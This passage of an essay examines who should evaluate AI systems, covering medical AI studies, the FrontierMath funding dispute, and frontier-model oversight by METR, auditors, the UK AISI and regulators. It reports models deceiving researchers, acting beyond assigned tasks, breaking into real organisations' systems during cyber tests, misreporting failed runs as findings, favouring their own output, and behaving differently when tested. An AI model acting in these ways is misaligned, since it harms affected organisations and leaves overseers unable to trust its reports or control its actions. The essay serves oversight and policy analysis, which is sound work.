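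The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others didn't. Outside physicians then checked the records of a sample of visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

These are good results for a tool in everyday use, and using outside physicians as raters was a safeguard. But the raters read notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult reads the same notes, so clinicians who had it may have written fuller ones to get a green signal, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. Penda also coached its clinicians and encouraged them to use the tool. Another chain of clinics might see less benefit if it only installed the software, which is the fidelity explanation for the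 authorship effect.

Outside researchers got a much less favorable result from a different OpenAI product, ChatGPT Health, which launched on 7 January 2026 and gives health advice to the public. *Nature Medicine* published their test on 23 February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and presented each one in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had independently decided how urgently each patient needed care.

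ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the symptoms were played down, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The patient's race and gender made no significant difference.

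The 52% is less precise than one would expect from 960 responses, because those responses came from only 60 cases, and only some of the cases were emergencies. If the chatbot got nearly every version of a few emergencies wrong, those few could account for most of the failures. Even so, sending patients with ketoacidosis home for a day is a serious fault, however rare such patients are.

It is tempting to put the Kenyan and New York results side by side and credit the difference to independence. But the studies asked different questions:

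| | Penda Health | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the study | Penda and OpenAI | Icahn School of Medicine |
| Intended users | Clinicians | The public |
| Cases | Real visits to primary care | Written cases, from mild illness to emergencies |
| Standard | Clinicians without the tool | Three physicians' judgement |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | 52% of emergencies rated too low |

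The same model could easily produce both results. In Nairobi, a clinician had examined the patient and could ignore the tool, and most visits were probably routine. The New York test included many of the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous, and the chatbot's advice went to the patient without a clinician reviewing it first. The test also didn't establish whether people would do better without the chatbot. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes senior author Girish Nadkarni as saying that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care.

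Independence may have mattered more in choosing what to study. OpenAI had a commercial reason to study whether its model helped clinicians, and less reason to publish a test of how its new consumer product handled the hardest emergencies. It had already examined emergencies in HealthBench, which found earlier models unreliable at them. OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But about 40 million American adults use ChatGPT for health advice each day, according to OpenAI figures cited in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, and someone deciding whether to go to hospital is likely to rely on its answer despite the disclaimer.

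Nadkarni is also a kidney specialist who has built prediction models, and he is the chief AI officer of a large hospital system. So in the New York test, a builder reviewed someone else's product.

### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, caused one of the best-known disputes about who pays for AI tests, even though mathematics answers are much easier to mark than medical advice and so should leave less room for a conflict of interest.

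Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write original problems that would take a specialist hours or days. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also turned out to have had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

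Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

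Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch wrote in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

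When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. As with Epic's sepsis model, both the tester and the test were different.

Epoch prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It promised to disclose funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they started work. The benchmark's page now has a conflict-of-interest notice. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems, and it had already commissioned harder ones by the time Epoch publicly explained the terms.

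In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors may have gone unnoticed for longer because Epoch had to keep most of the benchmark private to stop models from learning the answers, so few outsiders could check it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest part of the corrected version, so this part is now of little use for distinguishing the best models.

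### Models graded on Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the output against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

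Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count 65% as a failure because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. One of the mistakes is a reason to worry about using AI to evaluate AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, which someone reading only the report could easily have believed.

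*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports the next round. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to be careful about letting a company's model grade its own answers.

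An organisation comparing these two models by their index scores would have seen almost no difference. This is a good argument for local evaluation, and a hospital could do the same by grading models on last month's discharge letters. But the 17-point gap is less reliable than it looks. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, three or four tasks could have produced all of it.

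The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. In October, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that a model has mastered keeps a test useful, but it also makes it more likely that models will fail every task that remains.

Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could do their jobs, and they might have preferred that it couldn't. They also knew their work well enough to notice a cluttered chart or a false finding, which an outsider might have missed. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which compares models with professionals, partly addresses the risk of bias by having experts compare pieces of work without knowing which came from a model and which from a person, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point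 out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job.

### Safeguards for expert-written tests

Using different experts for training and grading would address the blind spot that Rao carried from her March answers into her June rubrics. A developer could bar anyone who had written training material for a model from writing or grading its tests for a set period, such as a year. Suppliers would have to keep records of who did what and let someone check them, because confidentiality agreements may prevent experts from saying which company they worked for. The two groups should also differ in background. If intensive-care doctors wrote the training cases, the test writers should include a family doctor and an emergency nurse, who see patients before blood results are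 available.

Hidden test items prevent a model from memorising their answers, and can also reveal whether it has memorised others. Suppose a model solves 80% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen and 70% of 50 whose solutions it hasn't. With only 50 hidden solutions, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the gap would have to be about 14 points to be reasonably sure that something was wrong. A set of 50 can therefore catch only fairly large leaks. Hiding the solutions but not the questions gives less protection, since a company can pay its own mathematicians to solve the problems. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, so a second group of experts should check hidden items before anyone uses them.

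Experts and test makers should declare who paid them, who owns the test, and who can see the answers. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's funding without explaining OpenAI's access to the problems, which mattered more for judging o3's score. Contributors need this information before they start, while they can still refuse. For a medical benchmark, the declaration should include how many of the physicians had also been paid to train the models being tested.

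The contract has to include the right to publish before anyone knows the results. Epoch could publish scores for any model, and did so when o3 scored lower than OpenAI had announced. But it had agreed not to name its funder without permission, and it couldn't give the problems to another group that wanted to repeat the test. A doctor who grades answers for a supplier may have fewer rights. If Rao noticed that a model kept recommending that patients with ketoacidosis be sent home, her contract would need to let her report it to someone outside the company.

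## Who should evaluate frontier AI systems

If Rao reported the ketoacidosis answers, someone would have to decide whether they were serious enough to delay the model's release. That could be the model's developers, a separate safety team in the same company, an outside research group, a paid auditor or a government institute. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and, for frontier models, access to the model. An outsider sees only as much of a frontier model as the company allows, whereas a bank's own validator can inspect the bank's model.

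| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Standing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest | None | Can fix faults, but may not control release | Complete |
| In-house safety team | High | Weak | Depends on management | Nearly complete |
| Outside research groups | High, but few people | Fairly strong | Mostly from publicity | Whatever the company grants |
| Paid auditors | Strong on procedures, less so on models | Weak if the company picks them | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
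| Government institutes | Varies | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Strong if a law supports them | Strong if a law supports them |

These are rough judgements, and two companies or two institutes may differ a lot.

### Developers and in-house safety teams

Developers see a model's faults first. They know what they changed recently and which shortcuts they took in training, and if the model starts cheating on its training tasks, they can stop the run the same day. An outsider might not hear about it for months. But developers are in Rao's position with far more money at stake, so their tests are better used for finding faults than for deciding whether a model is safe.

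A safety team didn't build the model but has nearly as much access to it as the people who did. The best recent evidence for such teams comes from OpenAI, which had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, the company confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing.

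So insiders can find a serious fault and have enough standing to stop a launch. OpenAI probably gave something up by shelving the model, which seemed likely to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. A model that deceives people and ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. It would be harder to shelve a model that customers loved and that was dangerous in a way they wouldn't notice. Outsiders also seldom hear about models that a company should have shelved, though they do hear about the ones it shelves.

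Insiders with complete access can still miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet and broken into other organisations' systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search relied on an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

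Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. It also supports the case for outside review, because staff found the gap while preparing for METR's review, before METR had read anything. Rao might likewise notice that the new arrivals are missing from her data as she prepares it for Lindqvist.

A company can make its internal review partly independent. Two internal reviewers assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which four of their colleagues had written, and Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR. Reviewers will probably read more carefully when their names and conclusions are public, but these reviewers still had the same employer as the people whose work they assessed. Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include not holding equity in the company they evaluate.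 Employees of AI companies usually hold equity in their employer, so most in-house safety teams would not meet this criterion.

### What METR could see

Outside research groups can combine technical skill with a much smaller stake in the result. They can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. A safety team from one of the four could not have done this assessment, because the other three would not have given it access.

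METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different amounts of access. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that presumably helped its case and mattered because the survey was small.

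METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved a report whose evidence didn't support it.

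The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

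The reason an AI system is judged safe matters more than the verdict. If a system with weak safeguards is safe only because its capabilities are limited, it won't stay safe for long, since more capable models arrive every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with the same expertise and no ties to Anthropic who read only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since an account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But much of the best evidence about safeguards carries the same risk, so anyone who evaluates them needs to see that evidence unredacted.

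The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which was still the company's own account, and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, but the reviewers were in much the same position as the FAA when it relied on Boeing's description of the 737 MAX's software.

METR's access has since improved a great deal. In mid-October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and gave six people equipment, desks in its offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its next review, METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July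 models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review covered a different section from the October one, so it doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

The wider access came with more secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list what they couldn't discuss. The public now has a much better informed reviewer, but can't check the reviewer's reasoning. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer than Anthropic does. But METR reported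 that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group should read the same material and reach its own conclusion before it sees METR's.

### Auditors and government institutes

Paid auditors would be most useful for checking whether a company does what it claims to do. Somebody has to confirm that the monitoring covers every use of a model, that staff read the alerts, and that a test environment is cut off from the internet. This takes patience and many people more than research talent. A routine check of settings might have caught the problem The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A large firm could make the same checks at six companies every quarter, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic.

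Auditors are less effective when the test itself may be unreliable. They can confirm that a company ran its alignment tests without knowing whether a misaligned model could have passed them. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for business, and a law can require them to give it access. It can run the same tests on every developer's models, and it may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that it can't share with a private evaluator. It can also publish unfavourable findings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network 43 times. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people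 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on this in August 2026.

But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute therefore discovered a serious problem partly by exposing the public to it. AISI has since changed that practice. The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts also happened during tests. An outside partner had built those tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Independent evaluators can still be careless, so someone needs to check their safety procedures too.

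### Who chooses, pays and overrules

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, pledging, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor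 model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December. The published commitments also don't require it to change anything an auditor objects to.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken into other organisations'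 systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model until it is close to release.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can overrule the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Mostly METR's donors, judging by past practice | Anthropic decides how to respond, and can redact some evidence |
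| European Commission | The Commission | The public | The Commission's leaders and the EU's courts |

OpenAI has an arrangement similar to Anthropic's. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

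In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. When he first promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That was too generous, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The comparison would be much fairer under a law like the one he now proposes, as long as the regulator chose the evaluators or could at least reject a company's choice.

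David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He has a point, because a leading company has an interest in rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. But legislators could address that by applying the rules only to the most capable models and not letting Anthropic draft them. The objection is much weaker against the idea that someone other than the developer should be able to stop a dangerous training run.

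Companies could also give up some control without waiting for a law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so. If the trust chose the reviewer every time, management would at least not be choosing who reviews its own work.

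### Outsiders have conflicts too

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

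Gyges is right about authority and probably about numbers. The charge about independence is harder to judge. The accountants' code would treat these friendships as a familiarity threat, and such friendships might well lead a reviewer to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. But METR has twice told Anthropic in public that its evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer usually wouldn't do. Still, we can't tell from METR's published criticism whether a reviewer without these friendships would have been harsher.

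An evaluator with no ties to AI companies might also know less. People who have worked inside a frontier company know where to look. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI, which METR now assesses. A job that a reviewer hopes to get is more worrying than one they have left, because a blunt review could ruin their chance of being hired. Evaluators could agree not to join a company for a year or two after reviewing it. They would need better pay in return, since AI companies can offer several times what a nonprofit does.

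Dependence on the company for access may be the most serious conflict of interest, because it affects every outside group without a legal right to access. A company can be slower to invite a harsh reviewer back, and reviewers can anticipate this without being threatened. Granting access for a fixed term would weaken this pressure, particularly if the company had to explain publicly why it was ending access early.

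Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) illustrates a different interest. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Both points are sound, but Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made them. It also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, which it advertises on the same page. An evaluator shouldn't sell monitoring products to a company whose monitoring it evaluates.

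Paid auditors want to be hired again, and there is good evidence that this affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants began to pollute less.

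The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether assignment, pay or the repeated measurements caused most of the effect. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring alignment, which probably makes the result more worrying for AI. If auditors misreport a number that anyone with the right instrument can check, they could distort a judgement more easily.

The accord leaves AI companies free to use the system that failed in Gujarat. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture may do careful work, but it earns money when businesses trust Claude. The accountants' code generally forbids an auditor from having a close business relationship with a client unless the relationship is insignificant.

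### AI models as evaluators

AI models already do some of the evaluation, mainly because there is too much for people to read. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at one a minute would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work.

Anthropic also had a Claude model, Mythos 5, review its August risk report. The company gave the model access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. The disclosure was proper, but it fixes the problem no better than it would for Rao. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assessed Mythos 5, among other models. If a hidden fault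 made the model untrustworthy, its review of the report would be untrustworthy too.

Even a model with no hidden fault could have a milder bias, since the models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work.

Evaluators sometimes have to judge research, such as whether a proposed safety method is worth pursuing. A company could test models on this by giving them pairs of proposals that experts have already compared and asking which is better. A model that agreed with the experts on 30 of 50 pairs might still be guessing, because coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in ten. If the company tested five models and reported only the best score, luck alone would produce a score that high about 40% of the time.

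The company would also need a second group of experts to judge the same pairs. If the two groups agreed only two-thirds of the time, many of the first group's answers would be debatable, and the company couldn't fairly expect a model to match them all.

Models may be far better at finding a false statement in a report than at choosing between research proposals, which is a harder and vaguer task. A company could test how well they find errors by planting 20 in a draft, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no", and seeing how many a model catches. It should try models from other developers as well as its own. Until someone publishes such results, it makes sense to use AI to search for possible problems and have people decide how serious they are. People should also read a random sample of what the AI did not flag, since Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts.

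### What carries over from medicine and aviation

Developers shouldn't set the pass mark for tests of their own systems, whether the system is a hospital ward alert or a frontier model. Anthropic sets the thresholds for its own risk reports, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but an outside body should approve such changes before anyone knows which models they affect. Evaluators also need to be told about every late change to a system. This didn't happen during the certification of the 737 MAX, with severe consequences, and it could happen with AI because a company can keep training a model after evaluators have tested it.

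Other lessons transfer badly because evaluators can't yet check their predictions against outcomes. Karandeep Singh's team could compare Epic's sepsis scores with what happened to the patients. No frontier model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that METR and Anthropic were assessing, so they can't calculate an AUC for their predictions. They have to argue from what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and how good the monitoring is. Honest experts can disagree about such arguments for a long time, so independence matters more than it does for a sepsis alert and is harder to replace with a statistical check.

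A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In a review published in March, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Rao's model gives the same score whether or not anyone is watching, and a wing generates the same lift with or without an inspector on board. Evaluators of frontier models therefore need records of ordinary use, which only the company has, as well as their own tests.

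Testing a frontier AI system can itself be dangerous. Tests by AISI and by Anthropic's partner both reached real computer systems. By contrast, Rao's silent trial can't hurt anyone except the patients the model would have missed anyway, and engineers can test flight software in a simulator.

Regulators must also certify an airliner before it carries passengers, whereas a frontier model may be in use inside its developer's offices for months before release, with access to code and other sensitive systems. An inspection just before release therefore misses part of the danger. Reviews of finished reports come even later. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. Evaluators would have to be present from the start of training to be much use in preventing harm.

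The division of labour proposed for Rao's hospital could therefore work for frontier models with a few changes. Developers would run most of the tests and hand over the raw results, and their in-house safety team could stop a training run at any hour. Outside researchers would work in the company throughout and choose which tests to repeat, while auditors would check that the monitoring was switched on. A government body would select the researchers and auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies, and be able to block a release or a training run. It should also be able to see everything the researchers and auditors see, because a regulator that depends on summaries can't tell when one is missing something.

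Such a body would need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Governments could borrow some for a few years at a time, with rules about which companies they may review. Until a law creates such a body, the companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign their auditors.
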